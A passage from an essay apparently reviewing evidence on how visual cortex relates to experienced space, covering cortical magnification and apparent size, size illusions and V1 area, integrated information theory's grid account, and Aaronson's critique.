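People with aphantasia may still have some spatial experience when they solve the task. Phillips, who is aphantasic, distinguishes visual-object imagery, which includes colour, brightness and visual detail, from spatial imagery, which represents layout and shape more abstractly. He thinks most people with aphantasia lack only visual-object imagery. They score at least as well as others on questions about spatial imagery, such as whether they can easily imagine turning a solid figure. The two kinds of imagery may also depend on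 different parts of the brain. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of 46 experiments in which spatial imagery activated the upper visual pathway, which runs towards the parietal cortex, while object imagery mainly activated the lower pathway on the left.

*Vividness of mental imagery*, a 2026 study, offers the simpler explanation that people with very low vividness scores do not think in pictures at all. Many of them say their thoughts take the form of knowledge about things. The two views are compatible if someone can be aware of a layout without picturing it. The usual questionnaire cannot show whether this happens, because its questions are about how vivid an image is, not whether one imagined thing seems to be to the left of another. In a 2003 study, Graham Dean and Peter Morris found that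 vividness scores did not predict performance on rotation tasks, but answers to some questions about the particular shape did, including how easily people could imagine it turning.

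## The size of visual cortex and the size things appear

If the layout of V1 affects experience, the simplest way it could do so is by making objects look larger when they activate more of its surface. This idea is easier to test than Lehar's principle about dimensions, because anatomists have measured how much of V1 serves each part of the visual field and psychologists have measured how large things look.

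### How V1 divides its surface

Cortical magnification is the amount of cortex that serves each unit of the visual field. Tatsuji Inouye, and independently Gordon Holmes and William Lister, discovered the map of the visual field in V1 by comparing the paths of bullets through wounded soldiers' skulls with the parts of the visual field the soldiers had lost. *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons do not Scale with Changes* reports that they also noticed that a large share of V1 serves the centre of gaze.

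In 1991 Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt estimated that, at E degrees from the centre of gaze, V1 devotes

M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75)

millimetres of cortex to each degree of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.) That comes to about 23 millimetres at the centre and 1.6 millimetres at 10 degrees, a ratio of about 14. For areas the ratio is the square of this, about 200. Estimates vary. Another one, of 16 square millimetres per square degree at 2 degrees from the centre, amounts to 4 millimetres per degree, where Horton and Hoyt's formula gives 6.3. A disagreement of that size makes little difference here.

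If the amount of cortical surface responding to an object determined its apparent size, a coin would look about 14 times as wide when we looked straight at it as when we looked 10 degrees to one side. Things look smaller away from the centre of gaze, but not by nearly so much. In *The Perceived Size and Shape of Objects in Peripheral Vision*, Baldwin, Burleigh and colleagues (2016) had 17 people look at a disc 1.43 degrees across while a second disc appeared to one side for a fifth of a second. They used an eye tracker to check that people kept looking at the central disc. To look the same size as the central disc, the outer one had to be 30 per cent wider at 15 degrees, 34 per cent wider at 30 degrees, 28 per cent wider at 45 degrees and 6 per cent wider at 60 degrees.

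Adding up M across the central disc gives about 23 millimetres of cortex, shared between the two hemispheres. The same disc at 15 degrees takes up only 1.6 millimetres. To take up 23 millimetres there, it would have to be about 18 degrees across, nearly 13 times as wide as the central disc, but participants needed it to be only 1.3 times as wide for the two to look the same size. Apparent size also doesn't follow M between 30 and 60 degrees, where M falls by about half but discs looked larger at 60 degrees than at 30.

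The brief flashes do not explain the gap. In another of Baldwin's experiments, 32 students could take as long as they liked to draw how a disc 30 degrees away looked. On average they drew its height and width at between 71 and 84 per cent of the true size. Older studies disagree even about whether things look smaller or larger at the edge of vision, which they would not do if the effect were 14-fold. Lighting may be part of the reason they disagree, since brightly lit objects there tend to look too large.

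*How is visual separation assessed?* describes an account on which perceived size depends on how many V1 neurons represent the object, rather than how many millimetres of cortex do. This account would make nearly the same false prediction unless neurons were more than ten times as dense in the outer parts of the map.

A better defence is that later stages of vision correct for magnification, treating 1.6 millimetres of cortex at 10 degrees as equal to 23 millimetres at the centre. Something like this is probably true. If so, apparent size depends on which cells are active and how the rest of the brain uses their signals. The amount of tissue does not help explain apparent size, except as a possible source of small errors in the correction.

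The extra cortex at the centre seems to help us see detail. Benson, Kupers and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance*, measured magnification in 163 people. They found that it also differs between directions at the same distance from the centre of the visual field, and that these differences broadly match how well people do on visual tasks at those locations. A street atlas likewise prints the city centre at a larger scale to fit more in, and readers do not take the larger scale to mean that the centre is larger than the suburbs.

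### A sphere that fills more of the map

Activity in V1 can spread further when an object looks larger, even if its image on the retina stays the same size. Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006), in *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, showed five people a picture of a hallway with one sphere near the front and another towards the back. Both spheres spanned 6.5 degrees of visual angle, but the far one looked at least 17 per cent larger.

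The researchers then scanned participants' brains while each sphere flickered in turn and participants looked at its centre. They measured the response in five strips of V1, each responding to points farther from the centre of gaze than the last. Activity extended 20 per cent further for the far sphere on average, measured in degrees of the visual field. When the researchers replaced the hallway with a plain grey screen and showed flat discs, one of which really was 25 per cent wider, the difference in V1 was about the same. With only two converging lines and some shading to suggest depth, the illusion weakened and the difference in V1 dropped to 9 per cent.

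Brain scans measure blood flow, which may reflect signals arriving in V1 rather than the firing of V1's own cells. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys reduce this doubt. *Size Constancy Mechanisms* describes an experiment in which Ni and colleagues showed monkeys rings against a picture of a corridor. When the ring was at the back, receptive fields in V1 shifted towards the ring's centre, and when it was at the front, they shifted outwards. After an inward shift, a cell whose receptive field normally lies just outside the ring can respond to its edge, so the ring excites cells farther out on the map.

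*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* reports the suggestion that V1 maps perceived size rather than the retina. But Murray's measurements match experience when expressed in degrees of the visual field, not in millimetres of cortex. Murray and colleagues estimated that activity for the near sphere reached the part of V1 that normally serves points 2.9 degrees from the centre of gaze, and that activity for the far sphere reached the part for 3.5 degrees. Horton and Hoyt's formula puts these parts about 27.4 and 30.0 millimetres from the centre of the map, a difference of only 10 per cent. If distance on the cortex determined apparent size, the far sphere should have looked 10 per cent larger, but it looked at least 17 per cent larger. This gap proves little by itself, because the study had only five participants and the formula describes an average. It fits the results with peripheral discs,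 though, since in both cases V1 matches experience only after someone converts positions on the cortex into positions in the visual field.

The match also fails for some illusions. Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022), in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position*, found that V1 responses were consistent with what people see in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but found no sign of the curveball illusion, in which a falling disc with a moving pattern inside seems to veer sideways when seen from the corner of the eye. If V1 activity determined where things appear, it should have shifted in both illusions.

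### People with larger and smaller maps

In *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity*, the V1 map of the central 8 degrees of the visual field ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere across 29 people. If the maps have the same shape, the largest is about 1.46 times as long in each direction as the smallest. The simplest principle therefore predicts that the person with the largest map sees everything as nearly 50% wider than the person with the smallest does. No matching task could reveal this difference, because the comparison disc would look larger too.

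Illusions avoid the problem because two objects look different to the same person. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical circle surrounded by large ones. Murray's hallway is a version of the Ponzo illusion, in which depth cues make one of two identical objects look larger. Schwarzkopf, Song and Rees (2010), in *The surface area of human V1 predicts the subjective experience of object size*, reported that both illusions are weaker in people with a larger V1.

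They measured the illusions in 30 people by asking which of two objects looked larger, and mapped the central part of V1 in separate scanning sessions days or weeks apart. *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlations with V1 area as −0.38 for the Ebbinghaus illusion and −0.48 for the hallway illusion. V1 area therefore accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation between people in the Ebbinghaus illusion and 23 per cent in the hallway illusion. The areas of the neighbouring maps V2 and V3 had no significant relation to either illusion.

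Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggested that the connections through which surroundings influence an object's apparent size may have a fixed length. In a larger V1, a connection of the same length covers less of the visual field. Between the smallest and largest of the 29 maps, its reach would fall by about a third, so the surroundings would have less effect. Some anatomical evidence from monkeys supports this, as the branches of certain V1 neurons do not vary in length with magnification across the map. On this explanation, the size of V1 affects how strongly context alters apparent size, but a larger V1 does not make things look larger.

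In a follow-up study, *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013) tested 26 people, 17 of whom had taken part in the first study. This time each surrounded circle appeared beside a plain one. People with a larger V1 tended to see the surrounded circle as smaller, with correlations of 0.41 for large surrounding circles and 0.43 for small ones. The result for large surrounding circles conflicts with the idea that context has a weaker effect in people with a larger V1, which predicts that large circles would shrink the target less for them.

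It also casts doubt on the first finding. The ordinary Ebbinghaus illusion is the difference in shrinkage between the two surrounds, and if a larger V1 goes with nearly the same extra shrinkage in both, that difference should hardly change with V1 area. Schwarzkopf and Rees report a correlation of −0.48 between V1 area and a "classical illusion index", but they calculated the index by subtracting each person's average shrinkage from the largest average in the group. The index therefore falls as average shrinkage rises, and does not measure the difference between the surrounds.

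Urale and Schwarzkopf (2023), in *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions*, tested an account that could explain the extra shrinkage. It holds that contours close together on the cortex attract each other, which enlarges the target, while contours farther apart repel each other, which shrinks it. Repulsion would then have more influence in a larger V1, where the surround is farther from the target. They varied this distance within the same person. In the first experiment, 12 people judged targets separated from their surround by 0.14 to 4.5 degrees, and the targets looked larger when the surround was closer. In the second, the figures appeared farther from the centre of gaze, where lower magnification brings target and surround closer together on the cortex. The targets again looked larger, as predicted.

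Jastrzębowska and colleagues tried to replicate the link between V1 area and illusion strength in 30 new people and could not. The correlation was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.35 to 0.40) for the version of the Ebbinghaus illusion modelled on the earlier work, and 0.005 (about −0.37 to 0.38) for the hallway illusion. In each case the data were about four times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one. With 28 people in each analysis, the confidence intervals exclude the original values but not weaker correlations.

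Some differences in method could matter. Participants were free to move their eyes, and they adjusted one object to match the other instead of choosing the larger. The Ebbinghaus circles were also half the size of those in the earlier study, because a published description had given radii as diameters. Even so, the link between V1 area and illusions now looks too uncertain to support a theory of experienced space.

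### What V1 contributes

The peripheral discs refute the simple form of the claim that V1's layout constitutes experienced size, although the hallway results seem to fit it. Someone could revise the claim so that a millimetre of cortex stands for different extents in different places, but it would then describe only a second-order correspondence, which does not depend on V1's physical layout.

Feedback is the most likely reason V1 responds differently to the two spheres. Murray and colleagues point out that judging depth from perspective requires combining information from a large part of the scene, which neurons in later areas are better suited to do. Song, Schwarzkopf and Rees (2011), in *Interocular induction of illusory size perception*, found that the Ponzo illusion was just as strong when the object was shown to one eye and its surroundings to the other, so it does not depend on signals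 from one eye alone. Yoo and Joo (2023), in *Behavioral examination of the role of the primary visual cortex*, describe a study in which a demanding task at the centre of gaze reduced the effect in V1, perhaps because people then processed less of the hallway.

It is unclear what V1 contributes to the experience. Feedback from later areas might alter the V1 activity that makes the sphere look larger, or the later areas might determine the apparent size while the change in V1 is a side effect. Yoo and Joo tried to interrupt the exchange between V1 and later areas by showing a scrambled image immediately after the spheres. In six people, the illusion stayed at about 1.1 degrees with or without the scrambled image, at sphere durations of both 100 and 300 milliseconds. But the hallway had already been visible for half a second, so feedback about its depth could have reached V1 before the spheres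 appeared.

The size of the map may instead affect how precisely people see. *Variability in visual cortex size reflects tradeoff between local orientation sensitivity* found, in two separate groups of 20, that people with a larger V1 could distinguish finer differences in orientation. But Schwarzkopf and Rees found no relation between V1 area and the ability to tell which of two plain circles was larger.

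Moutsiana, de Haas and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical idiosyncrasies predict the perception of object size*, propose a way in which coarse signals could make things look smaller. Suppose the brain locates the two edges of a circle by finding two peaks of activity. If the edges are at −a and a, and the receptive fields blur each one by an amount σ, the activity at position x is proportional to

exp(−(x − a)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x + a)²/2σ²).

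With little blur, the peaks lie at the edges. As the blur (σ) grows, the two humps overlap and their peaks move closer together. For a circle one degree across, the peaks are 0.88 degrees apart when the blur is 0.4 degrees, and they merge when it reaches 0.5 degrees. A later stage that estimated size from the distance between the peaks would therefore underestimate the circle's size.

Moutsiana and colleagues tested this idea against the judgements of ten people, including four of the researchers, at 12 places in the visual field. Plain circles looked smaller where small groups of V1 neurons had larger receptive fields (r = .43). The amount of V1 surface serving each place had no overall relation to apparent size (r = .00). The 120 measurements were not independent, because they came from only ten people, but the correlation with receptive field size was still .29 after the researchers removed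 differences between people and between distances from the centre of the visual field. The model predicted much larger errors than people made, which suggests that some later process partly corrects them.

Objects in peripheral vision look modestly smaller, and precision explains this better than cortical surface area does. Feedback explains the hallway effect. Neither explanation requires experienced size to be the physical extent of active cortex.

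### Why covariation is better evidence than resemblance

The resemblance between V1's map and a scene provides almost no evidence about experience, because any theory on which V1 passes on information about position is compatible with such a map. Physiologists can even trace the map in anaesthetised animals. Changes in V1 activity are more informative when appearance changes but the retinal image does not. If V1 only relayed the image, the two spheres should have produced the same activity, so Murray's result has a likelihood ratio well above 1 in favour of some link between V1 and the processing of apparent size.

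Comparisons within one person are stronger evidence than comparisons between people, whose brains and habits of judgement differ in many ways. In the first study by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, V1 tended to be smaller in larger brains, and in the follow-up, men and women differed in how strongly the surrounding circles affected them. The researchers accounted for both differences, but could not account for any they hadn't measured. Most such differences disappear when the same person sees two spheres in the same scanner.

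Covariation doesn't show whether activity in V1 causes the experience of size. Murray and colleagues averaged the response from 6 to 10 seconds after each sphere appeared, long after participants had seen it, so the V1 activity could have resulted from the experience or shared a cause with it. Researchers would need to change V1 and observe what happens to apparent size, so cases of missing or altered cortical connections matter. Even then, changing how much cortex is active usually changes which cells are active. When the far sphere's activity spread further across V1, it reached cells that normally signal an edge farther from the centre of gaze. Those signals could make the sphere look larger regardless of where in the brain the cells were.

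## Integrated information theory and grid-like cortex

Nearby neurons in V1 are strongly connected, while neurons farther apart may have no connections to each other. According to integrated information theory, these lateral connections make space look extended. In this theory, the tissue's size and folding make no difference to experience as long as the cells affect one another in the same way.

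The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004 and has revised it several times since. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it, and it is one specific experience. It is a single whole, so someone looking at a bedroom does not see its left and right sides separately. It has definite limits, just as the visual field includes nothing behind the head, and it has a structure of parts and relations. The theory calls these properties axioms and turns each into a requirement on the physical substrate. For example, because an experience is a whole, the neurons that support it must affect one another in such a way that dividing them into separate groups would lose something.

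When several overlapping sets of neurons meet the requirements, only the one with the most integrated information counts, according to the theory. Integrated information measures how much a set would lose if it were divided at its weakest point. A theorist then works through every subset of the selected neurons to derive a cause-effect structure, which, according to the theory, is identical to the experience. So if space looks extended, the structure must have a corresponding property, and the theorist can look for physical systems whose structures have it.

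### Spots and how they overlap

*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does* uses the word "spot" for any part of experienced space that someone can pick out. In the night sky, a spot can be as small as one star or as large as the whole sky. Haun and Tononi propose that space feels extended because of four relations among spots:

- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Inclusion: every spot includes other spots or lies within them.
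- Connection: for every spot there is another that partly overlaps it, and the part they share is also a spot.
- Fusion: for every spot there is another that partly overlaps it, and the two together make up a spot.

Anyone can check these by looking at the front edge of a desk. The left two thirds and the right two thirds share the middle third, which is itself a stretch of edge, and together they make up the whole edge. The exceptions are the whole visual field, which nothing larger includes, and a single point, which includes nothing smaller.

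Haun and Tononi define other spatial properties from these relations. A spot's location is the set of larger spots that include it, much as an address places a house in a street, a town and a country. Its size is the number of spots it includes. The distance between two spots is the smallest spot that extends to both.

This account needs medium-sized spots. If experience contained only separate points, nothing would join them, and if it contained only the whole, it would have no distinct parts. If it contained the points and the whole but nothing in between, every point would belong to the whole, but the points would have no order among themselves.

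The next step is to identify a physical system whose cause-effect structure has the same relations. Tononi and Boly call a grid "a natural guess".

### Eight units in a line

Haun and Tononi worked through a very small grid, a line of eight units labelled A to H, each of which is either on or off. If x is the total input to a unit, the unit will be on at the next step with probability

p = x⁵ / (¼ + x⁵).

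A unit that is on contributes 1 to its own input and ¼ to the input of each neighbour. An off unit therefore stays off if both its neighbours are off. It switches on with probability 1/257 if one neighbour is on and 1/9 if both are. A unit that is on stays on with probability of at least 0.8, so the line changes slowly.

The calculation starts with every unit off. For each subset of units, it tests whether they have a cause and an effect together that they would not have separately. For the pair C and D, the calculation treats every other unit as equally likely to be on or off. C can switch on only if B is on, so it stays off with probability 1 − 1/514. D can switch on only if its other neighbour, E, is on, so it has the same probability of staying off. Both stay off with probability 0.9961.

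Now cut the connections between C and D by replacing the signals that pass through them with random ones. C then has two unpredictable neighbours and stays off with probability 0.970, so the pair stays off with probability 0.9414. The formula for the pair's effect compares the two results:

0.9961 × log₂(0.9961 / 0.9414) = 0.081.

Haun and Tononi try every way of cutting the pair and keep the result of the least damaging cut, which is this one. They also calculate the pair's effect on other sets of units. The effect is largest on C and D themselves, and is only 0.041 on C alone.

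For the cause, the same calculation runs backwards in time. If C and D are both off now, the probability that both were off one step ago is 0.791. With the connections cut it is 0.828, so the cause has a value of

|0.791 × log₂(0.791 / 0.828)| = 0.052.

Here the cut raises the probability. A unit that is on is more likely to switch off when its neighbour is off, so with the connections intact it is more likely that only one of the pair had been on. The formula takes the absolute value, so a rise counts as much as a fall.

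The integrated information of the pair is the smaller of the two values, 0.052, on the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", as Tononi and Boly put it. This is more than zero, so the pair counts as a "distinction", the physical counterpart of a spot. A and D do not count as one, because neither affects the other and they share no neighbour, so separating them loses nothing. C and E do count, because both affect D and D affects both. More generally, a subset counts if it never skips more than one unit in a row, which is true of 133 of the 255 possible subsets.

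### From overlaps to an extended space

Different distinctions can involve some of the same units. C, D and E together have a cause and an effect over themselves, as do D, E and F, so both distinctions involve D and E being off. In the theory, such an overlap is a relation if the two distinctions specify the same state for the shared units and every possible cut would weaken the overlap.

DE is also one of the 133 distinctions, so the overlap itself corresponds to a spot, as connection requires. CDEF is another distinction, as fusion requires. CDE includes DE. It also overlaps itself, because its cause and its effect involve the same units. The distance between BC and FG corresponds to BCDEFG, the smallest distinction that includes both.

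Of the 8,778 possible pairs of distinctions, 7,976 have a relation of this kind. Haun and Tononi found that 117 of the 133 distinctions extended to larger ones, smaller ones or both, while the other 16 picked out single units. They then scrambled the wiring, keeping the number of units and connections the same. The scrambled network had 153 distinctions, more than the line, but none was fully extended, so having many distinctions is not enough to make a structure spatial.

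A larger grid can have a two-dimensional structure. We can cover a line with short overlapping stretches so that no point lies in more than two of them, but if we cover a surface with small patches, some points must lie in at least three. Mathematicians define dimension as this unavoidable number of overlapping pieces minus one. Haun and Tononi apply a close analogue of this definition to distinctions. Under it, their line has one dimension, and a honeycomb grid, in which each unit has six neighbours, has two.

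The dimension depends only on how the distinctions overlap, so a folded sheet of cortex could support a flat experience. This fits the argument by Lehar's critics that a row of stored elements can carry the information in a cube. But the theory also requires the matching relations to consist of causes and effects in the substrate as it is now. Tononi and Boly deny that a pair of coordinates is spatial in itself, because the numbers specify a place only within an existing space.

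When Haun and Tononi switched on C, D, E and F, as a bright patch would, the same 133 subsets still counted, but only 75 of the distinctions were extended. They still regard the structure as generally spatial, but such a large drop does not fit experience well, because a sky looks no less extended when half of it is bright.

There also seem to be more distinctions than are needed to account for the experience. A line of eight points has only 36 unbroken stretches, and several distinctions can pick out the same stretch. For example, BDE and CDF have the same cause and effect as CDE. Haun and Tononi hold that attention highlights whole groups of distinctions at once, so perhaps nobody could tell these three apart by introspection. But then introspection cannot confirm the one-to-one match the theory requires, and they accept that the match at this level is an inference.

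### A map that does the same job

Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, simulated two systems that turn an eye towards a bright dot. In each, seven light receptors send signals to a row of seven units, which control four muscles. A dot to one side makes the muscles pull unevenly until the dot reaches the middle receptor. Neighbouring units in the row have weak connections to each other in the "grid" (a weight of 0.075, compared with 1 for a unit's connection to itself) and none in the "map".

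Both systems usually centred the dot within 50 steps, and their typical movements were indistinguishable across 2,000 simulations. An observer could also work out the dot's position about equally well from either row's activity. By the usual standards of neuroscience, both systems represent the dot's position and use it in the same way.

The theory nevertheless treats them as completely different. The grid is a single entity with 79 distinctions, which have the relations that extendedness requires. The map's seven units are not connected to each other, so each is a separate entity with one distinction. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the map could not experience space. By similar reasoning, Tononi and Boly conclude that present-day computers would experience nothing even if they did everything people do.

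Grasso and colleagues also consider scrambling the wires from the receptors to the grid, and scrambling those from the grid to the muscles to compensate. The eye would still follow the dot, but according to the theory, a dot moving steadily across the retina would seem to appear at one random place after another. (Moving the cells of V1 around with every connection intact, as Pylyshyn imagined, would change nothing.) The system's behaviour would not reveal the change in experience, and critics have developed this difficulty into a general objection called the unfolding argument.

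Grasso and colleagues compare the grid to visual cortex and the map to the pretectal nuclei, groups of midbrain cells that help control the eyes. Damage to the pretectal nuclei has only indirect effects on what people see. Damage to the visual cortex on one side can remove half of visual space, often without the person noticing the loss, and can shrink the space they can imagine. These findings fit integrated information theory, but they also fit any other theory that places visual experience in the cortex. Better evidence would come from changing the connections between neurons without changing their activity, which some researchers have tried to do.

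The contrast gives the theory some definite implications for anatomy. Parts of the thalamus contain maps of the senses but lack sideways connections between the cells that relay signals to the cortex, so they are not grids. Worden, however, places experienced space in the thalamus. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, is a grid, but to contribute to a person's experience it would also have to belong to the main set of neurons that the theory selects. Tononi and Boly expect to find that set mostly towards the back of the cortex.

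### Depth and apparent size

Haun and Tononi do not settle whether experienced space has two dimensions, three or something in between, and they do not explain why it seems to have a centre from which we look out. Leaving out depth is a large omission, because Lehar began with it.

*Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), a companion study, describes the neural substrate of experienced space as two-dimensional grids stacked into a dense three-dimensional lattice. The lattice's third direction runs from one area of the cortex to the next, not from near to far, so it does not by itself supply the missing dimension. By the rule about overlaps, the extra connections could even give the structure a third dimension unrelated to depth. The theory still needs a calculation of what such a lattice would feel like.

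Apparent size is a problem even in two dimensions. If a spot's size is the number of spots it includes, size grows much faster than length. A line of four units would have only 14 distinctions under the rule that gives 133 for a line of eight. Because of cortical magnification, a coin should cover many more units when we look straight at it than when we see it peripherally. It would then include many more spots and look vastly larger, but the experiments with peripheral discs found only a modest difference.

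Haun and Tononi could reply that apparent size also depends on the pattern and strength of the connections, which vary across the visual field. They already use this variation to explain why researchers disagree so much about the geometry of visual space. The differences in connections might cancel out the differences in the number of units, or grids in later areas might correct for them. Without a calculation, however, this reply could fit almost any relation between cortex and apparent size.

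### Whether the description was made to fit

The four relations may fit a grid so well because Haun and Tononi already had grids in mind when they decided to study space. They also chose their model's settings to produce a structure that was "especially clear and easy to describe", though they report that other settings gave similar results.

Some of the match is close to automatic, because two overlapping stretches of a line always share a stretch and combine into a longer one. Any system whose parts correspond to such stretches will therefore have connection and fusion, whatever the stretches are made of. The calculation adds to this by selecting mostly groups of neighbouring units without using any information about where the units are. The scrambled network shows that this does not happen with all wiring.

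But a scrambled network is a weak comparison, and this one also had some negative connections, so it differed from the line in more than its layout. Haun and Tononi did not test, for instance, a branching network or a grid with a few long-distance connections. They say that a general account of which systems have extended structures is beyond the scope of their paper. Their result therefore shows that a grid is sufficient for an extended structure, but not that it is necessary.

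A related complaint is that the account is only an exercise in topology, the mathematics of how regions connect. Tononi and Boly reply that the account puts experience before mathematics. They argue that people have notions such as intersection and union because experienced space has this structure, and that experienced space has it because of the grids in the cortex. This may explain where topology comes from, but it does not remove the worry about fit, because topology would describe experienced space equally well if the brain produced that space in some other way.

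A better answer would be to predict a wiring pattern that anatomists have not yet found. *Why does time feel the way it does?* attempts this for the feeling that time flows. It infers a substrate of directed grids, whose connections run in one direction, and suggests looking for them in brain areas that deal with sound, speech and music. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that there is no clear evidence of them so far. Finding directed grids in those areas would be stronger evidence for the theory than the match with V1, because anatomists already knew about V1's sideways connections. For colour, Tononi and Boly propose to work in the opposite direction, from the details of neural circuits to the structure of the experience, because people cannot pick out parts in a shade of blue.

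*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) compares distinctions to carbon atoms, which form graphite or diamond depending on their arrangement. It makes a stronger claim, treating the theory's account of space as validation of the theory. But people should be able to pick out overlapping regions even if the cortex only represents where things are, because the regions of a room do overlap. This ability may therefore be about as likely on either view, and so provide little evidence for the theory.

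Haun and Tononi deny that representing space is enough to make experience feel extended. They point out that a dreamed sky feels extended when there is no sky to represent, though a defender of representation can answer that a sleeping brain still uses codes it acquired while awake. Their more important argument concerns relations that a network leaves implicit. If each layer of visual cells combines signals from small groups of neighbours in the layer below, no cell in the next layer encodes that unit A is two places from C and six from G. Tononi and Boly accept that a brain could work out these distances when it needed them, but object that the visual field seems to have all its distances at once, without our having to compute anything.

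The argument for grids depends on whether someone's experience really contains all of those relations at every moment. If it does, it is reasonable to look for a substrate that contains them all too. But experience may only seem to contain them because we can find any distance by attending to it, and a brain that computes distances on demand would produce the same impression. The playing-card test gives us reason to distrust such impressions.

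### Aaronson's conscious grids

Integrated information theory applies to every physical system, so it has some surprising consequences outside the brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out one in his 2014 post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. The theory measures the amount of consciousness in a system by a quantity called Φ (phi), which Aaronson took to be, roughly, the information that passes between the system's parts across its weakest division.

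Aaronson described a device that multiplies n input numbers by a fixed table of values, an operation similar to one DVD players use to correct errors. Because every large part of the output depends on every large part of the input, Φ comes to half the information in the device and grows in proportion to n. With n at about 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

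Tononi accepted the conclusion and, as Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, added that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. He argued that when we look at a blank screen, we are immediately aware of a vast number of positions and distances on it, so something physical must specify them, and a grid can do this whether its elements are on or off.

Aaronson objected that being a wall need not feel like anything just because seeing one does. He also asked why the argument should favour walls over ropes. Splitting a square grid of a million gates down the middle requires cutting 1,000 connections, while splitting a line of a million gates requires cutting only one. By the measure he used, Φ is about √n for a grid of n gates but stays tiny for a line of any length. Yet a rope also looks extended, and its points have an order that the points on a wall lack.

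Later work on the theory has weakened this contrast between grids and lines. Φ is now the sum of the integrated information in all the distinctions and relations, and Grasso and colleagues treat their row of seven units as meeting the requirements for experience. The theory therefore treats grids and lines more consistently, but it does so by accepting that lines may also be conscious.

The disagreement is about what can count against a theory of consciousness. Tononi argues that common sense was wrong about the sun going round the earth and could also be wrong about whether grids are conscious. Aaronson replies that we need some clear cases to fix what we mean by a word. If a new kind of thermometer gives a lower temperature for boiling water than for ice, we conclude that the thermometer is faulty. He adds that Tononi also relies on common opinion when he counts it as a success that the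 theory implies the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, is not conscious. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, but the cerebellum could have a separate consciousness of its own, and we cannot dismiss that possibility if we take it seriously for a mesh of logic gates.

In *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, Aaronson explains that he objects to the apparently arbitrary way the theory gives vast amounts of consciousness to some simple things, not to the idea that simple things have some consciousness.

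Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, try to make the consequence easier to accept by arguing that an inactive grid would experience only an empty, unchanging space, without objects or a sense of time. They suggest describing consciousness by several measures, including how complex the cause-effect structure is and how much it varies over time. The grid would then score highly only on Φ. This revises the theory, because Tononi and Boly hold that Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and the grid would still experience space.

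Anyone who uses this theory to infer grids from the extendedness of experience has to accept that result. Someone who finds it unbelievable can still suppose that grids support spatial experience in brains. But then some other feature of brains must also matter, and we cannot tell which from the extended look of the sky.

### Doubts about the axioms

The identity between experience and cause-effect structure depends on the axioms and the requirements drawn from them. Aaronson was unsure that the requirements were true, and could not see how they led to Φ rather than to some other measure. He asked why the definition of Φ kept changing if they did. Haun and Tononi's work on space changed the definition again five years later by introducing a new way to measure the difference that a cut makes.

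Tononi and Boly defend each axiom by asking whether anyone can conceive of an experience that lacks the property it describes. This works better for some axioms than for others. It is hard to imagine an experience that nobody has. The axiom of exclusion, which states that an experience contains exactly what it contains, also seems hard to deny. But Tononi and Boly combine it with a further principle, "what exists is what exists the most", to reach a much stronger claim, that where two sets of neurons overlap, only one of them can be conscious. Someone whose visual field has definite limits cannot tell by introspection whether a smaller set of the neurons underlying that experience has a lesser experience of its own.

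Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, agree that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, but they consider it a reasonable assumption. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that exclusion conflicts with the axiom that experience exists for itself, because it makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds the system. Barrett and colleagues answer that an experience can exist for itself and still depend on outside conditions, as long as it does not depend on an observer's point of view. This answer removes the contradiction but gives no reason to believe in exclusion.

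Even someone who accepts all the axioms cannot yet apply the theory to a brain. Its formulas require the probability of each possible next state given the present state alone. In most models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and Barrett and colleagues argue that the formulas then have no unique answer. The line of eight units avoids the problem because its units have no memory and no internal parts. Nobody has calculated a cause-effect structure for real cortex, so the claim that V1 has an extended one relies on V1's resemblance to a very simple model.

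Barrett and colleagues still regard the theory's account of space as a notable achievement, and say that no other major theory of consciousness has developed one. They also distinguish a weaker version of the theory, in which researchers look for brain properties that help explain features of experience without claiming that the properties and the features are identical. Under this version, the sideways connections in V1 could help explain why a dark sky looks extended, without implying that a mesh of logic gates experiences anything.

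## The blind spot and other tests of cortical wiring

Each eye has a patch of retina without light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This blind spot lies about 15 degrees to the outer side of where the eye is pointing, and is roughly 6 degrees wide and 8 degrees high. The part of V1 that maps it receives signals only from the other eye, whereas the cortex around it receives signals from both. If sideways connections in V1 make space look extended, as integrated information theory holds, this unusual wiring might make distances across the blind spot look different from distances elsewhere.

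### Why nobody sees a hole

With both eyes open, each eye covers the other's blind spot, but people see no hole with one eye shut either. PBS's *Blind spot demonstration #2* (2001) has the reader look at a dot with the left eye until a hatched square interrupting a vertical line falls on the blind spot. The square disappears, and most people then see the line as continuous.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that the brain does not need to fill the gap left by the blind spot. On his account, we would see a hole only if the brain represented one, and having no representation of an area is different from representing it as empty. No part of the cortex has ever received signals from that part of the retina, so nothing registers that they are missing.

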